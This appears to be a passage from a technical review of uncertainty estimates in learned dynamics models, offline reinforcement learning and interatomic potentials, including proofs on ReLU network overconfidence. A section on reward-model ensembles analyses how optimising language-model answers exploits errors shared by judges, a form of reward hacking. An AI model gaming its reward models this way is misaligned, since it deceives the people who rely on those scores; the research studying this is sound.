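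They compared an ensemble of five networks with two alternatives. The first, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times (here 20), randomly switching off parts of it each time, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. The second replaces a network's last layer with a Gaussian process and adds a learned variance. The table gives the error and uncertainty for pressure relative to their values on fastbacks. The AUC measures how well a car's average uncertainty distinguishes the new body style from fastbacks.

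| Method | Body style | Relative error | Relative uncertainty | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Notchback | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | Estate | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Notchback | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Estate | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian process | Notchback | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian process | Estate | 1.24 | 1.04 | 0.72 |

No method reliably distinguishes notchbacks from fastbacks, so each fails this test as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. But the pressure error is only about 4 or 5% higher on notchbacks than on fastbacks, so even a score that tracked error perfectly would barely change. The ensemble's error is a third higher on estates than on fastbacks, and the disagreement among its members separates those two body styles well.

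Even then, the ensemble's disagreement grows by only 11% while the error grows by 35%. Rescaling can't correct this, because a constant factor would raise the uncertainty on fastbacks by the same proportion. However, disagreement ranks the points on a car's surface by error about equally well for all three body styles, with a rank correlation of about 0.55. Tangsali and colleagues found the same lag in the size of the uncertainty on aircraft wing sections at angles outside the training range, where they tested only the two alternatives to the ensemble. The factor by which uncertainty rose was only 70 to 77% of the factor by which error rose, compared with 82% for the car ensemble on estates.

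In their crash simulations, by contrast, the models made large errors on familiar inputs. The inputs are the thicknesses of 33 parts at the front of a car, each varied by up to 20%, and the seven test designs lie within the range of the training designs. In two of the seven, the outcome depends mainly on how the structure rebounds. The Gaussian process model's error on those two was 3.54 times its error on the other five, but its uncertainty was 0.99 times as large. For Monte Carlo dropout, the error was 1.77 times as large and the uncertainty 0.89 times. This resembles the cart hitting its end stop, where a model also mispredicts an abrupt event close to its training data. The comparison includes only two such runs and no ensemble, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

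### Forces between atoms

An interatomic potential is a function that computes the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from their positions. A simulation repeatedly computes the forces and uses them to move the atoms by a small step, so a learned potential is used in much the same way as a dynamics model. Researchers train potentials on quantum-mechanical calculations and often use ensemble disagreement to decide when to trust them.

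Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's models keeps growing as inputs move further from the training data. They trained on about 4,300 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene, and built ensembles of 100 models in four ways: resampling the data, applying dropout, starting from different random weights, and taking snapshots of a single training run. They then squeezed and stretched a perfect crystal of each material, by up to 10% for diamond and 20% for the other two, and compared the predicted energy with a quantum-mechanical calculation at each spacing.

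In all four, disagreement rose modestly as the spacing left the range of the training data, but more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. SchNet, a more modern kind of network, was also overconfident, and its disagreement levelled off in some cases. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that disagreement can show that a model is extrapolating but not how far. They suspected the cause was the network's activation function, which flattens out for large inputs, but the function's outputs were also flat at ordinary spacings, so this can't be the whole explanation.

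This is stronger evidence than a correlation over a mixed set of inputs, because the experimenters changed one quantity step by step. Far enough along the sweep, distance and error both increase, but disagreement tracks neither. The evidence covers one element and mostly one property, so it does not show how often other potentials behave this way.

Other tests of potentials give very different answers:

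- Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, compared the disagreement of four models with error on 3.76 million held-out molecules and found a rank correlation of only 0.229. Calling the half with less disagreement reliable was right 57.6% of the time, while calling every molecule reliable was right 60% of the time.
- *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, cites work by Shuang and colleagues on defects in materials, in which the disagreement of six large pretrained models had rank correlations of 0.88 with energy error and 0.70 with force error. It also describes a study that found weak and unstable correlations.
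- *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) describes an ensemble trained on ice and tested on larger blocks of ice and on liquid water. The atom with the most disagreement was also the worst predicted and the farthest from the training data.

### Why the results differ

An uncertainty score can track both prediction error and distance from the training data only if error rises with distance, which depends on the problem. Error does rise with distance in *Foundation interatomic potentials capture structural disorder in metallic glasses* (2026), where the four structures farthest outside the training data have about twice the usual force error. *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials* (2026) reports a case where it doesn't, based on how irregular each atom's surroundings are. Structures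 with large errors are more irregular, but so is much of OMat24, one of the training collections used for comparison. The badly predicted structures are therefore closer to the training data by this measure than the well predicted ones are. Irregular structures are presumably hard to predict even when the training data contain many of them.

The choice of distance metric also matters. The plasma study measures Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data, not from the nearest training example. With data from two different machines, the centre might lie in a gap between them, so an input could be close to the centre and far from every example. The metric also uses only a few scalar parameters. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues trained only on C-Mod and tested on SPARC cases whose scalar parameters overlapped with C-Mod's. The error was 2.3 times as high and disagreement 3.2 times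 as high as with a model trained on both machines, and the ensemble flagged 67% of the cases as unfamiliar. The machines differ in their walls and coils, which the scalar parameters don't describe. Disagreement therefore reflected a difference that the distance was poorly suited to measure, and Kumar and colleagues warn that distance between inputs can miss such shifts.

The choice of test inputs can change a correlation even if the model and the score stay the same. Suppose a score can't rank errors within a set of ordinary molecules. Adding very unusual molecules with large errors and large disagreement would produce a high correlation, but the score would still be useless for choosing among the ordinary ones. This may be part of why one ensemble of potentials reaches a correlation of 0.88 and another 0.229. The two also differ in their models, materials and measures of error, so we can't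 tell from these figures alone whether the test inputs contributed to the gap.

The correlation between distance and error also makes it hard to tell which of them a score follows, as it did for the simulated robots. Suppose distance and error have a linear correlation of 0.8. If a score is distance plus random noise and has a correlation of 0.9 with distance, its correlation with error would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the score is instead error plus the same proportion of noise, its correlation with distance would also be 0.72. The plasma ensemble's correlation of 0.73 with distance could therefore come from a score that responds only to error.

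The partial correlation, which removes the part of each quantity that distance predicts, would distinguish the two. Writing r(u, e) for the correlation between uncertainty and error, and d for distance, it is

(r(u, e) − r(u, d) r(d, e)) / √((1 − r(u, d)²)(1 − r(d, e)²))

This is 0 for the score made of distance plus noise and about 0.78 for the score made of error plus noise. The calculation requires all three correlations on the same inputs. Kumar and colleagues report the correlation between disagreement and distance, but describe the link between disagreement and error only by quartile.

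The networks' errors and disagreements could also both depend on the size of the growth rate, which runs from 5 to 1,200 per second in the plasma data. If the networks tend to be wrong by a similar percentage everywhere, both will be larger where the growth rate is high, whether or not the input is unusual. Dividing both by the growth rate would test this. Even with that adjustment, the plasma data can't show how an uncertainty score responds to changed dynamics, because a single solver produced all the answers and the same input always had the same outcome.

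## What the performance of trained policies shows

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty penalty by how well the resulting policy performs in the real environment. A high return alone doesn't show that the penalty kept the policy away from the model's errors, because a penalty can also help for reasons that have little to do with dynamics error.

After their measurements, Lu and colleagues tested trained policies on twelve D4RL datasets, four each for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO, with settings chosen for each dataset, averaged 34.2. They then used one setting for all twelve datasets, with the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, rollouts of 20 steps instead of at most 5, and a rule that adjusts the penalty weight during training. This averaged 49.0. Taking the better of two such settings for each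 dataset raised the average to 57.8. An automated search for each dataset, over the penalty formula, its weight, the rollout length and the number of networks, raised it to 65.2.

The search chose the ensemble standard deviation or its square as the penalty formula for nine of the twelve datasets, which fits the ensemble standard deviation's high correlation with error. But these results don't isolate the effect of the formula. The setting that averaged 49.0 changed the formula, the rollout length and the weighting rule together. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the search raised the result from 24.9 to 105.8 while keeping MOPO's own formula, the largest learned standard deviation, so a better formula can't explain the gain. That run used 12 networks, 43-step rollouts and a penalty weight of about 39.

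Lu and colleagues suggest that policies benefit from imagined data that is unfamiliar but accurate. The success of long rollouts fits this suggestion, since longer rollouts can take the policy further from the recorded states. But if this were the whole explanation, a perfect model should work best, because all its unfamiliar predictions would be accurate.

### Training with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero everywhere, and methods that differ only in their penalty become identical. The table compares the results with those of MOBILE, a leading penalty method, run with its learned model. "Mixed" is another name for medium-replay.

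| Dataset | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

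Five of the nine scores fall below 20, although two of the HalfCheetah scores barely change. There was no dynamics error, so it can't explain the drops.

The cause lies in how these methods estimate value. Alongside the policy they train a value network, Q(s, a), to predict the total discounted reward that follows an action. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) the policy's action there. The estimate for one state therefore depends on the estimate for the next, which is called bootstrapping. The data for these updates come mostly from rollouts that start in a recorded state and stop after k steps. Many methods keep k at five or below so that model errors don't accumulate.

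Suppose the cart's recorded positions run from 0 to 2 m, it can move at most 0.2 m per step, and each rollout lasts five steps. For simplicity, treat the position as the whole state.

1. A rollout can get past 2.8 m only on its fifth step, which is also its last.
2. If it ends at 2.9 m, the training data gain a transition that leads to 2.9 m. They never gain one that starts there.
3. The update for the position before it uses the value at 2.9 m as part of its target, but no update ever corrects the value at 2.9 m. That value is whatever the network happens to extrapolate.
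4. If it is too high, the error spreads back along the rollout, shrinking only by the factor γ at each step.
5. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest estimated values, so it heads for 2.9 m. More rollouts end there, and the overestimate spreads further.

Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach, meaning that some policy can reach them at step k but no policy can reach them earlier. In online learning, the cart would continue from 2.9 m and the agent would observe what happens next.

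An experiment in a small test environment, where a point moves around a plane, confirmed the mechanism. With the true dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30, the trained policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. The policy succeeded when it was trained with the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, which made up 0.4% of the states in training. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because the correction changed only the suspected cause.

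Learned models also show signs of the problem. When Sims and colleagues trained on D4RL without a penalty, the value estimates rose beyond 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a value that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, so the policy had not found states where the model predicts enormous rewards. Dynamics errors could still contribute by putting the robot in a state that the value network was never trained on, but the true-dynamics experiment shows that the problem can occur without them.

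The results apply most directly to methods with short rollouts. Sims and colleagues extend their conclusion to every method with a dynamics penalty, including MOReL. However, the published version of MOReL used rollouts of up to 500 steps, and its penalised terminal state has a fixed value, so no value needs to be extrapolated.

### What the penalties respond to in practice

If dynamics error isn't the main problem on this benchmark, uncertainty penalties must be helping in some other way. Sims and colleagues propose that the penalties suppress edge-of-reach states by accident, because dynamics uncertainty tends to be higher further from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states are also more likely to lie.

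To test this, Sims and colleagues trained an ensemble of value networks, whose estimates vary most at states where training never corrects them, and compared that variance with MOPO's penalty. The linear correlations were 0.49 on Hopper mixed, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. These are modest, since even at the highest correlation, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. They also did not compare the penalty with dynamics error or input distance on the same steps. The penalty could therefore be responding to edge-of-reach states, but the correlations do not show that it responds to them more than to error.

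Lu and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty follows its prediction error more closely than it follows distance from the training data. Such an uncertainty score can still improve a policy mainly through its weaker link with distance. We therefore can't tell from a policy's high return whether the score tracks error or distance more closely.

Sims and colleagues also built a method, RAVL, that drops the dynamics penalty and bootstraps from the lowest estimate in the value ensemble. RAVL averages about 77 over the twelve D4RL datasets with learned models, compared with 80 for MOBILE, and still works when the true dynamics replace the learned model. They note that models for these benchmarks are already very accurate, so dynamics errors may matter more elsewhere. On tasks with camera images, they also used a dynamics penalty because it improved the results.

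### Selection by the optimiser

An uncertainty score can correlate closely with dynamics error and still fail to protect a policy from the model's mistakes. The correlation is measured over a whole set of inputs, while policy training favors the few where predicted reward is high and estimated uncertainty is low. Training therefore rewards the policy for reaching any input where the model is badly wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

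Suppose the model evaluates 1,000 plans for the cart, and the optimiser picks the one with the highest predicted return minus uncertainty. The error is how much the model overstates the return.

| Number of plans | Predicted return | Error | True return | Uncertainty | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 95 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 17 |

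The uncertainty is right for 995 of the 1,000 plans. Its correlation with error is 0.97, and its AUC for detecting the 100 plans with large errors is 0.975. But the optimiser selects one of the five exceptions, which a random choice would do only once in 200 tries on average. The selected plan has a predicted penalised return of 17 and an actual return of 8, less than any of the 900 ordinary plans would return.

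A larger penalty weight doesn't help. With weight λ, the five exceptions score 18 − λ and the ordinary plans score 10 − λ, so the exceptions always score higher. A high average correlation therefore isn't enough for MOPO's guarantee, which requires a condition to hold at every input.

Real policies don't try every plan, so training may never find the exceptions. However, selection would produce the drop in correlation on HalfCheetah's exploitative rollouts, even though those policies were optimized for high reward, not low uncertainty. Selection also makes the edge-of-reach problem worse, because a policy that maximizes estimated value will favor the most overestimated values. This is how 0.4% of the states could ruin training.

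### Penalising values, or not penalising at all

If an uncertainty score is an unreliable guide, one option is to do without it. COMBO, the method of Yu, Kumar and colleagues, trains a dynamics model and generates rollouts much as MOPO does, but lowers value estimates directly instead of subtracting uncertainty from the reward. During training it pushes the value network's estimates down on states and actions from the model's rollouts and up on those from the dataset. For a value function stored as a table, this has the same effect as subtracting

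β (ρ − d) / d_f

from each value target. Here ρ is how often the policy visits a state and action in the model, d is how often they appear in the dataset, d_f is their frequency in the mixture of real and imagined data used for training, and β sets the strength.

If half of the training data are real and half come from the policy's rollouts, a state and action that make up 2% of the rollouts and never appear in the dataset make up 1% of the combined data (d_f = 0.01), and their value target falls by 2β. If they make up 1% of the rollouts and 3% of the dataset, d_f is 0.02 and the target rises by β. The formula doesn't include the accuracy of the model's prediction. COMBO's penalty depends on data coverage, so it also lowers the value of unfamiliar but accurate experience, although the policy can still go there if the predicted reward is high enough.

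COMBO did better than the uncertainty methods on tasks that differ from the recorded behaviour. Its return on halfcheetah-jump was 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. In another task, a robot arm had to close a door using data from policies rewarded for opening it. COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts, MOPO in 66% and MOReL in 43%. Yu, Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap to the poor match between learned variance and error.

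But tuning can account for differences of this size. In Lu and colleagues' comparison on the ordinary D4RL tasks, their tuned version of MOPO averaged 65.2, COMBO 64.1, and the published MOPO results 36.7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to COMBO, because its settings were chosen without trying policies in the environment. Nobody has reported the same tuning on the jumping and door tasks, so it is unclear whether COMBO's advantage there comes from avoiding uncertainty estimates.

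Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, go further and remove the penalty on values as well. Their method, NEUBAY, treats 100 trained models as guesses about what the real environment might be. Each rollout uses one model throughout, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to identify which environment it is in and adapt. The paper illustrates the advantage with a choice between two slot machines. The dataset covers only one of them, which pays out half the time. A policy with a large enough penalty always plays the machine in the dataset. NEUBAY's policy tries the other one briefly, which loses a little reward if that machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

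On the twelve D4RL datasets, NEUBAY averages 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best method that uses pessimism. It does well on low-quality or varied data but worse on narrow data. On a set of maze tasks, it averages 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based competitor. Ni and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and varied its weight. Small weights kept the D4RL average between 79.8 and 80.4, while the largest reduced it to 57.4. The penalty did improve results on some datasets, including Hopper medium, where the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8.

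NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout. By default it stops when disagreement exceeds the highest value in the dataset, which often allows rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Lowering this limit to the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles of disagreement in the dataset reduced the average score from 80.1 to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5, respectively. If disagreement follows error, a stricter limit should instead have left more accurate imagined data and produced better policies.

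Ni and colleagues found that the shorter rollouts led to severe overestimates of value, as the edge-of-reach argument predicts. After H steps, the bootstrapped value is weighted by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 95% after 5 steps but only 13% after 200, so a long rollout relies mostly on the model's predicted rewards. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off, with short rollouts accumulating errors from bootstrapping and long ones accumulating errors from the model. Lu and colleagues' longer rollouts may therefore have helped by reducing bootstrapping as well as by supplying unfamiliar data.

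Pessimistic methods remain competitive. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* reports leading results with a method that compares a policy's expected value under each model in an ensemble and gives the most weight to the models where that value is lowest. Differences between the models' predictions then matter only if they change the expected value. If two models predict different angles for a robot's foot but the expected value is the same under both, the method applies no extra pessimism.

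### Ensembles of reward models

Language models have a similar selection problem. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge, and training or searching for high scores can find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers often average several reward models to reduce this risk. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all the models in such an ensemble may make the same errors on answers unlike their training data.

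Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for disagreement. Suppose each judge's error on an answer is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J judges and uⱼ is specific to judge j and independent of the rest. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that differs between them, and the shared error, c, doesn't affect how much they disagree. The scores alone provably can't reveal the shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers really were better.

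Selecting the answer with the highest average score favors answers whose averages are too high. If a language model writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average, the expected overstatement in its score is at most √(2v ln K), plus any offset shared by all answers to that question. Here v is the variance of the error in the average, and the limit assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With v = 1, the limit rises from 1.2 for two answers to 2.6 for 32.

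In tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges reduced the variance of the error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. That number may be too low, because they measured the errors against another learned judge, whose own random mistakes look like an error shared by all four. They avoided this problem by using mathematics questions with checkable answers. Averaging five judges led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using one, and overstated the chosen answer's quality less. With 32 answers to choose from, the five-judge average picked a correct one for 10% of the questions, although a correct one was available for about 37%. Penalising disagreement between judges gave no clear improvement over the plain average. The test used a very small language model that rarely answered correctly, so these percentages may not carry over to stronger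 models.

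## Proofs about the confidence of a single network far from its data

An optimiser can exploit a model only where the model is wrong and its stated uncertainty is low. Proofs can show where some common networks must have low uncertainty. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU classifiers, which are widely used, become almost completely certain about nearly any input far enough from the training data. The theorem covers networks that choose between classes, such as the ten handwritten digits. Most dynamics models predict numbers instead, and only part of the argument applies to them.

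### The theorem for ReLU classifiers

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple function, the activation, to each result. The ReLU activation is max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer gives a score fₖ for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

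pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With two classes, it equals 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the gap between the two scores.

The proof has four steps.

1. Every ReLU unit is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies and adds, so each score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, and each applies in a region with flat sides. The network is therefore piecewise linear.
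2. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray that travels outward from the origin can't leave a region and come back, because the line between the two visits would have stayed inside. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must end in one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the score of class k at distance t along the ray is aₖ + bₖt. The gap between two classes changes at a constant rate, so it grows without limit unless their slopes bₖ are equal.
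4. As the gaps grow, the softmax probability of the class with the steepest slope tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes, and the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. At distance 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At distance 20 the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It holds for almost every ray, because two classes can tie for the steepest slope along the others. It also requires that inputs can be arbitrarily large. The theorem doesn't show that the favoured class is wrong. The classifier's confidence rises whether or not its answer is correct, so at large enough distances it indicates neither error nor unfamiliarity.

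Recalibrating the classifier doesn't remove the problem. A common method divides all scores by a constant chosen using ordinary data. Dividing by 5 in the example would slow the growth of the gap to 0.1 per unit, but the confidence would still reach 0.99995, at distance 100 instead of 20.

The theorem does not apply to some other designs. In a radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, every score is close to zero, so the network gives the classes nearly equal probabilities. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation also prevents confidence from converging to 1. It rescales a layer's values separately for each input, which keeps the scores bounded.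 Confidence can still be high, because with two classes a gap of 10 between the scores gives a confidence of 0.99995. Batch normalisation uses averages from the training data and does not guarantee bounded scores. Some classifiers are built to become less confident far from the data, including one by Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*.

### Straight-line means and learned variances

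Some dynamics models contain a classifier, for example to predict whether a robot has fallen and the run is over, and the theorem applies directly to that part. The rest of the model outputs means and variances without a softmax. If it is a ReLU network, the first two steps of the proof still hold, so its predicted mean eventually becomes linear along any ray. The same is true of rays that don't start at the origin, such as one along which the cart's position stays fixed and its speed increases.

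The proof shows only that a network's predictions eventually become linear, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost at once outside the training range. For an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network trained on squared error, they proved that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. They also fitted straight lines to the predictions of ordinary networks outside the training range, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation.

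A network that extrapolates in a straight line may be correct. With constant friction, the cart's next velocity is a linear function of its current one while it moves in one direction, so a network that continues the line from 2 m/s to 4 m/s predicts correctly. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network learns a linear rule everywhere, given enough data covering every direction from the origin. When they left some directions out of the training data, the errors were much larger.

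Now suppose that air resistance slows the cart instead, by 0.025v² per step at speed v. At 2 m/s, the edge of the data, the cart loses 0.1 m/s per step, and this loss is rising by 0.1 m/s for each extra metre per second of speed. A straight line continued from there gives a loss of 0.3 m/s at a speed of 4 m/s, where the true loss is 0.4 m/s, and 0.9 m/s at a speed of 10 m/s, where the true loss is 2.5 m/s. Here the error does grow with distance from the data, because the true loss curves upward away from the straight-line prediction.

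Chua and colleagues used swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their networks. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested GELU, which is closely related to swish. They trained a network on x² for x between −3 and 3. At 200 and −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value is 40,000. Its predictions grew roughly linearly on both sides, and the predictions of 14 of 15 networks of various widths also grew without limit on both sides. The predictions of a network with sigmoid activations, which flatten out for large inputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Dynamics models with swish therefore probably extrapolate linearly too.

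The learned variance is another output of the same network. Networks usually output the logarithm of the variance, because taking the exponential then guarantees a positive number. On the last linear piece of a ReLU network, this logarithm is c + dt, so the variance itself is

σ² = exp(c + dt)

If d is negative, the variance shrinks towards zero, and if d is positive, it grows without bound. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s at the edge of the data, then ten units further out it is 0.008 m/s for d = −0.5 and 1.2 m/s for d = 0.5. No term in the loss makes d positive where the mean is going wrong. A regression network can therefore become certain far from its data, but unlike the classifier, it doesn't have to.

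Chua and colleagues saw both outcomes in practice, with variances that occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded. In a simpler example from *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) fitted a mean and a variance to noisy points along the curve x·sin(x), for x between 0 and 10. The mean was almost perfect within that range and poor outside it, but the variance did not increase outside the range. It was also too small inside the range.

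### Limits on the predicted variance

Chua and colleagues dealt with extreme variances by putting a floor and a ceiling on the predicted log-variance. If z is the network's raw output, they compute

z′ = z_max − softplus(z_max − z)

z″ = z_min + softplus(z′ − z_min)

and use exp(z″) as the variance. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x. Values well inside the limits therefore pass through almost unchanged, and extreme ones flatten out at z_min or z_max. The limits are themselves learned. A small penalty pulls them together, so that they settle near the lowest and highest variances that the model predicts on its training data.

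A later model, in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keeps this design. Its ensemble members share one learned pair of limits for each component of the state, to keep any member from becoming too confident or too uncertain.

The model's standard deviation can't rise above the ceiling, however large the error is. Suppose the limits correspond to standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.2 m/s. With air resistance, the prediction at 10 m/s was wrong by 1.6 m/s, eight times the largest standard deviation the model can output. MOPO's penalty uses the largest learned standard deviation, so with such a model the penalty has a ceiling too, while the error keeps growing with speed. A larger penalty weight could make the penalty match the error at a chosen top speed, but it would also raise the penalty on familiar inputs with moderate variance. Ensemble disagreement has no such ceiling because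 it depends on the means.

The limits protect against collapse only if the training loss keeps the floor in place. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a reproduction of the Robotic World Model, a learned dynamics model for robots, in which the loss does the opposite. The code draws a sample from the predicted normal distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true outcome y. On average this penalty is

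(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest at σ = 0, however wrong the mean μ is. Both limits fell steadily during training, and they rose instead when a likelihood loss replaced this one. A follow-up to the original work had interpreted the small variance as a sign that the environment contains little randomness. The formula shows that training would push the variance down in a noisy environment as well.

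### Drift towards an average prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report findings that seem to contradict the results above. As images and texts became less like the training data, their networks' outputs moved towards a constant prediction, close to the best one a model could make while ignoring its input. For a classifier, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. For a network that predicts a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the training outcomes.

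For example, if the cart's changes in velocity average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the model would fall back on predicting "no change, give or take 0.3 m/s". This is much less certain than its usual prediction, but it would be well calibrated as long as outcomes for the strange inputs are spread like those in the training data. A ceiling of 0.2 m/s on the standard deviation would prevent the model from making this prediction.

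Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets with three kinds of loss. Their tests included photographs with added noise, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by new users. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell each test set from the training data and used its average confidence that test examples came from the test set. Predictions were closer to the constant answer when this score was higher. Networks with a learned variance predicted higher variance as digits were rotated further or photographs became noisier, the opposite of what Detlefsen and colleagues found.

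Kang and colleagues found that the drift toward a constant answer comes from the later layers. The weights there respond strongly to the few combinations of features that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar image produces other combinations, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers calculated the output from the biases alone, it was close to the constant answer.

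These results are consistent with uncertainty following unfamiliarity, but they don't cleanly separate unfamiliarity from error. Each point in the comparison is an average over a whole test set. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues also kept only test examples the model had misclassified, so the lower confidence there could reflect error as much as unfamiliarity.

Predictions do not always drift toward the constant answer. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits specifically to make the network misclassify them, the signal grew and the predictions moved away from that answer. The same happened in a test of age prediction when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces, although blurring the faces had produced the usual drift. The network estimated higher ages for the speckled faces, and they suggest that it may have processed the uneven texture as wrinkles.

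The first exception matters for planning because a policy's search for high predicted reward is more like altering an image to fool a classifier than corrupting it at random. Kang and colleagues did not test dynamics models, so it is unknown how far the comparison holds.

### Scaling an input and changing its content

Both results can be true because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues keep the input vector's direction and increase its length, so the signal eventually outweighs the biases. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the images' content changes but their length as vectors stays about the same, so the signal fades and the biases take over. Their theory explicitly limits inputs to a length of at most 1.

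As a simplified example, suppose the gap between two class scores is 0.5m + 0.2, where m is the strength of the signal that reaches the last layer and 0.2 comes from the biases. A clear image with m = 8 gives a confidence of 0.985, while a corrupted one with m = 1 gives 0.67. If we multiply the corrupted image by 20 and the signal grows in proportion, the confidence rises to 0.99996, though the image is no more informative.

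Hein and colleagues' measurements show both effects. They trained classifiers on four image datasets and recorded the average confidence on ordinary test images and on smoothed random noise. They also multiplied raw noise images by increasing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%.

| Training images | Confidence on test images | Confidence on smoothed noise | Median factor to reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
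| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 |

Every classifier was less confident on noise than on real images, as Kang and colleagues would expect. But 0.825 is still a high confidence for noise, and scaling always raised the confidence to 99.9%. When Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise slightly to make the classifiers more confident, the average confidence rose to 1.000 in all four cases.

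Rocha and colleagues also conclude that both results are correct. They limit their claim about straight-line divergence to regression networks without normalisation, and they attribute the drift toward the average answer partly to the softmax, whose output can't diverge. The softmax can't be the whole explanation, since its output can approach complete certainty instead of the average answer. Their other reason, that little except the biases determines the output for unfamiliar high-dimensional inputs, is closer to what Kang and colleagues measured.

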